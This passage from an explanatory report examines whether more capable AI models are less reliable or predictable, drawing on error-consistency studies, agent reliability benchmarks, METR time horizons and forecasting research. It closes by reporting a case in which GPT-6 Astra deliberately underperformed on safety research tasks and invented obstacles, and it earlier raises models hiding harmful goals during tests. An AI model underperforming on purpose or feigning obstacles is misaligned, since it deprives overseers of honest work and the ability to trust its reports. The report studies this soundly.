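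The random share of a model's error rises with the length of its reasoning only if the consistent part stays small or stops growing. This could happen if the model misreads a task once at the start and then makes occasional random mistakes, or if it corrects errors that build up in one direction more easily than scattered ones. It is still unknown which of these applies to real models.

### How far the results reach

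The larger claim of *The Hot Mess of AI* is that if the errors of advanced AI are mostly variance, its failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a harmful goal. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The claim drew strong criticism, partly over its wording. The abstract published by the ICLR conference calls the paper's measure "incoherence", which to most readers suggests muddled or self-defeating behavior. A later version uses "error-incoherence".

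RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that it could pursue a goal very effectively. In an online reply, one of the authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

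Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. RobertM had written that in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replied that it rose with intelligence in two of the three settings and that results in the third were mixed. But those two settings were the survey and the small optimizers, and neither measured how a model's answers vary when someone repeats a question. The third setting is the one with real language models, so RobertM's description is the better guide to how they change with scale. The revised post calls the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and the effect of longer reasoning the most robust finding.

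Sohl-Dickstein also argues that people will give smarter models longer tasks, so the models' errors will vary more in practice. This forecast is reasonable, but it is not evidence of a tradeoff, because the tasks change along with the model. A smarter model may well be more accurate and vary less on the old tasks.

The two also disagree about extrapolation. Sohl-Dickstein points out that curves relating model size to training loss in small models have often held for much larger ones, and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. But training loss falls smoothly as models grow. Within a single family of models, error incoherence rises with size on some groups of questions and falls on others, so there is no comparable curve to extend.

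Hägele and colleagues state two other limits. Their method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it cannot measure hidden goals or most open-ended behavior. It also assumes that developers trained the model for the right objective. If the objective is wrong, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and the mismatch will remain as bias after the other errors have shrunk. The errors of very capable models would then be mostly consistent. RobertM adds that a model hiding a harmful goal could behave well during tests, and the few errors researchers saw would then look random.

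### Repeated errors can be hard to detect

When larger models get short factual questions wrong, their answers vary less from one attempt to the next. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. They took each model's most probable answer and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. This fits the finding that error-incoherence falls with size on easy questions.

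Errors that repeat should be easier to predict for someone who has the right answers, because they can test the model once and list the questions it gets wrong. Someone without the answers has to look for warning signs, and a common one is that the model gives different answers when asked again. This sign is absent when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, just as it is when the model is consistently right. Tan and colleagues measured how well detection works by the chance that a detector ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 50% is guessing. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the science questions, the figure was 88% for inconsistent errors but 46% for self-consistent ones.

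A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models seldom share them. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Detectors that use a model's internal activations did better than those that compare its answers. Adding a second model's activations raised their score on the same self-consistent errors from 79% to 87%.

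### Failures on easy questions

A user without access to a model's activations may simply assume that a model that handles hard questions will also handle easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest being 2023 versions of GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and edits to text or data. For each question, they estimated how likely an ordinary person would think people are to get it wrong, and they worded each kind of task in 15 natural ways.

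The models generally did worse on questions that people find harder, but there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could count on them to answer correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and it still failed some of the easiest ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals and text that does not address the question. Larger models and models further trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers and far fewer avoidant ones, but they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that the smaller or less trained models avoided. In a second study, people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could tell were hard.

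When a model avoids a question, its failure is obvious immediately, so a decline in avoidance makes supervision harder. Most of the avoidance in the early models, however, came from failing to produce anything that counted as an answer, not from caution. Deliberate statements of ignorance became more common with training, but not by enough to offset the overall drop in avoidance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training may have caused this drop, because it usually penalized hedged answers. If so, the tradeoff comes from a particular training method, and rewarding models for declining at the right times could reduce it.

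Greater capability can at first reduce predictability, as happened with addition. Early models failed at sums such as 20 + 183 so regularly that nobody relied on them. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more but sometimes failed at "Add 3913 and 92". The success rate had moved from near zero toward the middle of the range, where Q can be highest, and further improvement should bring Q down again. Larger and better-trained models were also generally less sensitive to how a question was worded, so that form of predictability improved throughout.

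Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models that use tools, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Evidence suggests that newer models fail on easy tasks much less often, but still do. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success across small changes to the prompt. On instructions about word count, GPT-5, the more capable model, fell from 96% to 88% under the stricter score, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%.

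*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four similar prompts. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to be right on every repeated try at all four prompts in a group, these five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored below 20%. The test is deliberately severe, because the researchers selected prompts on which a leading model's failure would be surprising.

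The top five models could produce a right answer in every group. Their strict score was not close to their score on single tries, as it would have been if they had always failed in the same few groups. Their remaining errors were therefore scattered, as the Hot Mess results would suggest for models with little bias left. But the combined score does not show whether the answers changed between identical tries or only between variants. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and someone who knows that can predict many of the failures.

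No published study has yet replicated the bias–variance measurement on models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from *CausalDS* (2026), which tested twelve models three times each on problems about cause and effect in data. When a model got a data-science problem wrong, it failed on all three runs about half the time, compared with about a third of the time for reasoning problems. Errors on reasoning problems were therefore again less repeatable, but *CausalDS* compares kinds of problem and does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning or a larger model.

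## Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task

AI agents built on models from 2024 to 2026 became much more accurate but only somewhat more reliable, which fits a lag rather than a tradeoff. The main evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who ran 15 models repeatedly on the same tasks. Part of the gap they found between accuracy and reliability reflects how they measured reliability. The rest matters in practice because agents that can do a task still often fail it on a rerun, and their stated confidence does little to predict these failures.

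### What a 90% success rate can hide

If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers write this chance as pass^8, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts as pass@8.

The 43% figure holds only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. The table compares three imaginary agents that each succeed on 90% of single attempts.

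| How the agent's failures are distributed | All of eight runs succeed | At least one of eight succeeds | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 43% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, half the time on the rest | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

The first agent is the best choice for a user who can recognize a good result and try again after a bad one. The third is better for unsupervised work, provided someone can identify the tasks it fails.

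### Measuring outcome consistency

The last column of the table shows Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, which is how far repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. For a task with success rate p, the score is

(2p − 1)²,

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. The score is 1 for a task the agent always passes, 0.64 at a 90% success rate, 0.25 at 75%, and 0 at 50%. It then rises again, so an agent that fails every task on every run is perfectly consistent.

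Expanding the square in the formula for outcome consistency gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the average Brier score of a forecaster who knows the agent's success rate on that task. Outcome consistency is therefore 1 − 4Q, where Q is calculated for a forecaster who knows the agent's success rate on every task. This Q is 0.09, 0.05 and 0 for the three agents in the table.

The preprint used a faulty version of the measure, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. The formula divided the variance across runs by the largest variance possible at the task's success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. But the variance included a standard correction for small samples, which multiplies it by 5/4 when there are five runs. Every task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the formula raised to zero.

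As a result, an agent that passed a task four times out of five scored zero, the same as one that passed three times. Four readers independently pointed out the mistake. Under the corrected formula, these agents score 0.36 and 0.04.

The corrected score is still slightly too high, because five runs of an unpredictable agent sometimes agree by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its true consistency is zero.

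### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that can browse the web and work with files. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026.

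The study has twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether five identical runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness covers whether accuracy holds up when tools fail at random, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability covers the confidence that the agent states after finishing a task. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination is how well it separates successes from failures. The third measure is the Brier score.
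- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. A language model acts as the judge.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to the tracker, the newest models were all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

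The robustness score is one reason the gap in the study may look larger than it is. This score is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Even the least accurate agent in the tracker scores 0.92, and the agent with the highest overall reliability scores 0.94, so a third of the overall score had almost no room to improve.

The other is temperature, which Rabanser and colleagues set to zero where they could, to remove the randomness from a model's word choice. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their usual randomness. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test of consistency.

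### More accurate agents are mostly more reliable

In Princeton's tracker, the most accurate agents mostly score best on overall reliability. The rank correlation between accuracy and reliability is 0.88, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. This is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability reduced reliability.

Outcome consistency needs more care because its formula favors agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. One way to correct for this is to convert each agent's score into Q and divide Q by its upper limit, V × (1 − V). The result is the share of uncertainty about success that would remain if someone knew the agent's success rate on each task.

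| Agents, grouped by accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Q as a share of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, 75–80% | 0.84–0.87 | 0.81–0.87 | 20–29% |
| Three agents, 62–71% | 0.80–0.84 | 0.69–0.71 | 33–35% |
| Five agents, 44–53% | 0.73–0.80 | 0.55–0.73 | 27–45% |
| Three agents, 17–28% | 0.69–0.76 | 0.69–0.80 | 36–39% |

The formula allows the lowest outcome consistency at around 50% accuracy, and the agent with the lowest score, 0.55, has 50.3% accuracy. But another agent with 52.8% accuracy scores 0.73, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the score. After the correction, the four most accurate agents have some of the smallest shares, so their failures depend more on the task and less on chance. The correction is rough, because the tracker combines two benchmarks and using only five runs understates every share by about a fifth. Still, these figures show no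 sign of a tradeoff.

One result from Rabanser and colleagues does suggest a tradeoff. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers propose that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. Consistent failure could explain part of this result. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds only 17% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent that succeeds 79% of the time.

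Other tests do not show that small models are generally more consistent. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most consistent model, followed by the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Calibration improved more than discrimination

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed about the same or got worse on GAIA. A model can therefore estimate its overall success rate well without being able to tell which tasks it has failed.

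Some of the improvement in calibration may be a by-product of accuracy. Suppose an agent's stated confidence is always 85%. If it succeeds 17% of the time, its calibration score is 0.32. If its accuracy rises to 80%, the score rises to 0.95, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, whereas most earlier models were overconfident.

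The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54. This score is the chance that the agent states higher confidence after a success than after a failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was so uninformative that a company would gain little by sending the least confident cases to a person rather than random ones.

Only three of the 15 agents have better Brier scores than a forecaster who always states the agent's average success rate. The most accurate agent's confidence has an average error of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for this simple forecast. A forecaster who knew the agent's success rate on every task would have an error of only about 0.05, even after allowing for the small number of runs. Most of the error in the agent's confidence therefore comes from poor estimates of which tasks it can do, and better predictors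 could remove that error.

The study's predictability score is a poor estimate of Q. It measures how well one predictor does, the agent itself, while Q depends on the best predictor in a family. The agent also states its confidence only after finishing the task, when it has already seen any error messages and failed searches. A low score means that agents judge their own work badly, which is a problem for users, but another predictor might still predict the failures well.

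### Different routes to the same result

Runs can differ without affecting the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents took similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found more stable behavior in 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks that required several tool calls. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order, and the runs differed mainly in the details passed to each tool.

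Only variation in the choice and order of tools was associated with failure, so a measure that counts every difference between two runs, including harmless differences in detail, would exaggerate the problem. The clarity of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

Variation between runs can be a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Mehta, in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark where each answer requires combining several facts. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. They were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, but only 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. The difference remained after Mehta controlled for question difficulty.

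This gives a user a predictor that needs no access to the model's internals and no training data. It is only moderately accurate, ranking a failure as more suspicious than a success 62–78% of the time, depending on the model. It also requires running the agent several times, which multiplies the cost.

Mehta's study also included 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench, with five runs per model. The models ranked in the same order for consistency as on HotpotQA, with Claude first, then GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that Claude solved 58% of a subset of ten tasks, GPT-5 32% and Llama 4%. The more accurate models were also more consistent, although three models and ten tasks are a small sample.

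### Agents that fail the same way every time

An agent can behave consistently across runs and still give wrong answers. On the HotpotQA questions where the models hardly varied their actions, 13–18% of the answers were incorrect.

One SWE-bench task shows how this happens. Astropy, a software library for astronomers, silently converted one type of data into another when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the four lines of code that did the conversion. Agents based on Claude and GPT-5 both misread the task as a request to keep the conversion but warn users about it. Each agent submitted a plausible patch on each of its five runs, and none of the ten patches passed the tests.

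Both agents have a perfect outcome consistency of 1 on this task. Someone who doesn't have the tests wouldn't discover the error by repeating the run, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. A second model often exposes such errors, but here both models made the same one.

Such failures come from a mistaken interpretation, so making the agent less random would not help. On this task it could only make the wrong patches more alike. More generally, if an agent succeeds 30% of the time on a task and a developer makes it always choose its most common result, it will fail every time. V falls from 0.30 to 0, and Q from 0.21 to 0. On a task with a 70% success rate, the same change would raise V to 1 and also reduce Q from 0.21 to 0. Removing variation therefore helps most on tasks where the agent already succeeds more than half the time.

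### Repeated success on easy questions

Much stronger models are also inconsistent across retries and small changes in wording. Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* score 96–98% on single tries, but average 85.8% when every try at a family of four similar prompts has to succeed. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. It failed at least once in about ten of the 136 families.

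A model passes a family only if it succeeds on all 16 tries, four at each of four prompts. If it had an independent 97% chance of success on each try, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. If it failed every try in 3% of the families and no tries elsewhere, it would pass 97%. The average of 85.8% lies between the two, so errors cluster in certain families, but models still succeed on some tries there.

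The gap between best-case and consistent performance was smallest for the strongest model. Twelve representative models each found a right answer at least once in 98.5% or more of the families, but their strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The stronger models on this test differed from the weaker ones largely in how reliably they found the right answer.

Kelly and colleagues wrote the first prompt in each family and kept it only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This selection puts those five models at a disadvantage, so their scores may exaggerate how much newer models have improved.

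### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also measures reliability by the length of the tasks an agent can complete at a required success rate. It estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's results. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

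*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% horizon, reports that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and about 137 minutes for GPT-5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends for the 50% and 80% horizons as "very similar".

Similar trends are evidence against a tradeoff. The fitted curve has the form

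P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b). If newer models became more erratic as they became more capable, b would fall and the 80% horizon would drop further behind. If b stays the same, both horizons double together.

For example, suppose the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. As the 50% horizon doubles from one hour to two, four and eight hours, the success rate on a half-hour task rises from 64% to 77%, 86% and 92%. But if the horizon doubles every seven months, the success rate on a given task takes about 16 months to rise from 50% to 80%. Rising from 50% to 99% would take about four and a half years, if the curve held that far.

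People who keep giving new models the longest tasks those models can manage would not notice this improvement, because every model succeeds half the time at its own 50% horizon.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It also considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

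The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Difficulty for the systems barely changed between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could move a model's 80% horizon from one end of the flat range to the other, so the ratio between its two horizons is only a rough guide to its reliability.

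METR's results also help separate chance from differences between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50%, so a forecaster who knew only that rate would get a Brier score of about 0.25. A forecaster who knew the success rate on each task would score at most 0.083, because only the mixed third would remain uncertain. At least two thirds of the uncertainty about GPT-5's success therefore came from differences between tasks.

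*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in agents' time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. This is plausible because errors compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its errors completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving its error rate to 0.5% per step raises this to 61%. An agent that became more capable at single steps but made more random mistakes would soon fail at long tasks, unless it also became better at noticing and fixing those mistakes.

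## Forecasts of what new models will do, and surprises

Developers can forecast how well a new model will predict text if they know how they will train it. Its benchmark scores are harder to forecast, and its behavior in an unfamiliar situation is harder still. Where researchers have forecast models' success on individual tasks, stronger models have been no harder to predict than weaker ones. Capable models badly surprised their developers in 2026, but the reports of those cases don't show that capability was the reason.

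### Training loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word after seeing the first three, and the overall loss is the average over every token in the test text. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and a probability of 90% contributes 0.11. A model with a low loss predicts text well, but people may still be unable to predict what the model will do.

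People can, however, forecast the loss itself. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models, datasets and computing power grow. Their exponent for computing power is about 0.05, which means that ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

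A scaling law predicts the loss for a given training method and a given amount of computation. It doesn't predict when a company will spend more or find a better method, so loss can fall faster than the earlier trend suggests, as it did in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Over nine months, the first line gives a fall of 0.017 and the second gives 0.117. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speedup at four to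 ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Forecasts that extrapolated progress over time failed, but the scaling laws may have held. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had been unable to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The first model to benefit came out around March 2026, close to the bend in the chart. On this account, people who followed the company could have expected a jump, though gw offers it only as the default explanation against which others should be judged. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computation, which would help show whether the new models left the old curve or moved along it faster.

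Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test text was small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The token change came long before 2026, so it could have distorted the earlier, flatter part of the record but can't explain a fall among the newest models. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, although the change is less clear and the two companies used different test data.

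### Abilities that appear suddenly

Most users want to know whether a model can add, translate or write a working program, not what its loss is. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued that no one can predict this from the performance of smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

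Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
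| 98% | 90% |

The left column improves steadily, but a test that accepts only perfect answers shows very little improvement until the model is good at getting individual digits right. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

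This explains many of the jumps, but a customer who needs the right total still sees a model go from useless to useful over a small range of sizes. The reply offers a better way to forecast, which is to measure partial success in small models and calculate when whole answers will start to come out right. OpenAI did something similar when it forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The method needs a partial score that rises before the full one does, and some tasks may not have one. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on certain tasks stays at the level of guessing until loss falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit.

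Trends can also reverse. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when the outcome was misleading. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4 did much better, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than single abilities. David Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated scores to models trained with ten times as much computation. The average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on a set of hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in a combined score, so the trend is less helpful for forecasting how a model will perform in a particular use.

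Loss alone would now be a poor basis for such forecasts. It can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the models improved a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that had about the same loss but a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o.

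In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used data from open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much a forecaster would miss by looking only at loss. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose 52% as fast as among the best open models. The uncertainty range is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

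The reverse also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index showed a matching change, Techkoll reports. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. OpenAI's models may have gained more from this skill at some times and more from pretraining at others, so that the combined score rose steadily.

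Forecasters therefore often extend the trend in the scores, which works until someone introduces a new method. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in the field, found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which came from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The date of the change also depends on the developer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, finds that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. A forecaster who used OpenAI's change to predict Anthropic's would have been right about the size but about a year too early.

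The growth rate of METR's time horizons is easier to establish than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A four-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that shift equals more than eight months of progress in either direction.

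Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score is a partial exception. The remark still seems fair for the full range of abilities, since the published forecasts cover only combined scores and a few well-chosen skills.

### Predicting success on single tasks

Once a model exists, an outside predictor can learn from the model's past results and estimate its chance of success on each new task. This directly tests whether capability trades off against predictability, because it measures both V and Q, where Q is the lowest error a given kind of predictor can achieve when forecasting success.

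Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predicted which questions 15 language models would answer correctly across 63 tasks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as particular kinds of knowledge or reasoning, and had a language model rate every question on each one. They then trained a second, much simpler model to make the predictions from these ratings. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the strongest models in the study.

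How much of an improvement 88% accuracy is depends on how often the model answers correctly. If it answers 75% of the questions correctly, always forecasting success would be right 75% of the time, so using the ratings removes about half of the wrong forecasts. If it answers 85% correctly, the gain is small. The ratings also beat two predictors that used only the text of the question, which is stronger evidence of their value. They did so especially on tasks and benchmarks not used in training, where such predictors usually do worst.

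In *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Pacchiardi and two colleagues forecast a new model's results from its answers to a small set of reference questions. About 100 reference questions were enough to match a predictor trained on several thousand, as long as the later questions were of a similar kind. All their methods did worse on different kinds of question. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), where they trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of question but poorly calibrated on new ones.

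#### Are stronger models harder to predict?

The GPT-3 experiment in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the cleanest comparison. The predictor's error was about 58% of the limit V × (1 − V) for both the smallest and the largest model. On that evidence, larger models were no harder or easier to predict than smaller ones after adjusting for their higher success rate.

Even this correction can mislead, as a simple calculation shows. Many forecasts of test results use item-response theory, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty:

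P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

For example, there might be five tasks with difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and a forecaster who knows this formula and all the numbers in it.

| Ability | V | Q | Q as a share of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.099 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.096 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.075 | 67% |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.025 | 92% |

The four models differ only in ability. As ability rises, Q falls, but the share more than doubles because the few remaining failures come mostly from tasks the model usually passes. We would therefore expect the share to rise even if stronger models were no more erratic than weak ones. A falling share would be surprising, and Princeton's agents come close to showing one. The formula treats success and failure alike, so agents with 75–80% accuracy should have about the same share as agents with 20–25% accuracy. But the strongest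 agents in the tracker had shares of 20–29%, while the weakest had shares of 36–39%.

Fithian used item-response theory to reanalyze METR's software tasks. On held-out results, the new estimates forecast success better than METR's under several proper scoring rules. If newer systems had become erratic in ways that neither ability nor difficulty captures, forecasts of this kind would get worse with each generation. Breaking down forecasting error by system and release date would test for that without new experiments.

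All these predictors are trained on graded questions with known answers, so they can indicate that a model will probably fail, but not that it will do something nobody thought to grade.

### A model that did worse work on safety research

OpenAI described such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, then a new model, sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they asked it for help with safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research on making models more capable, and about 10% when it described the work as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap.

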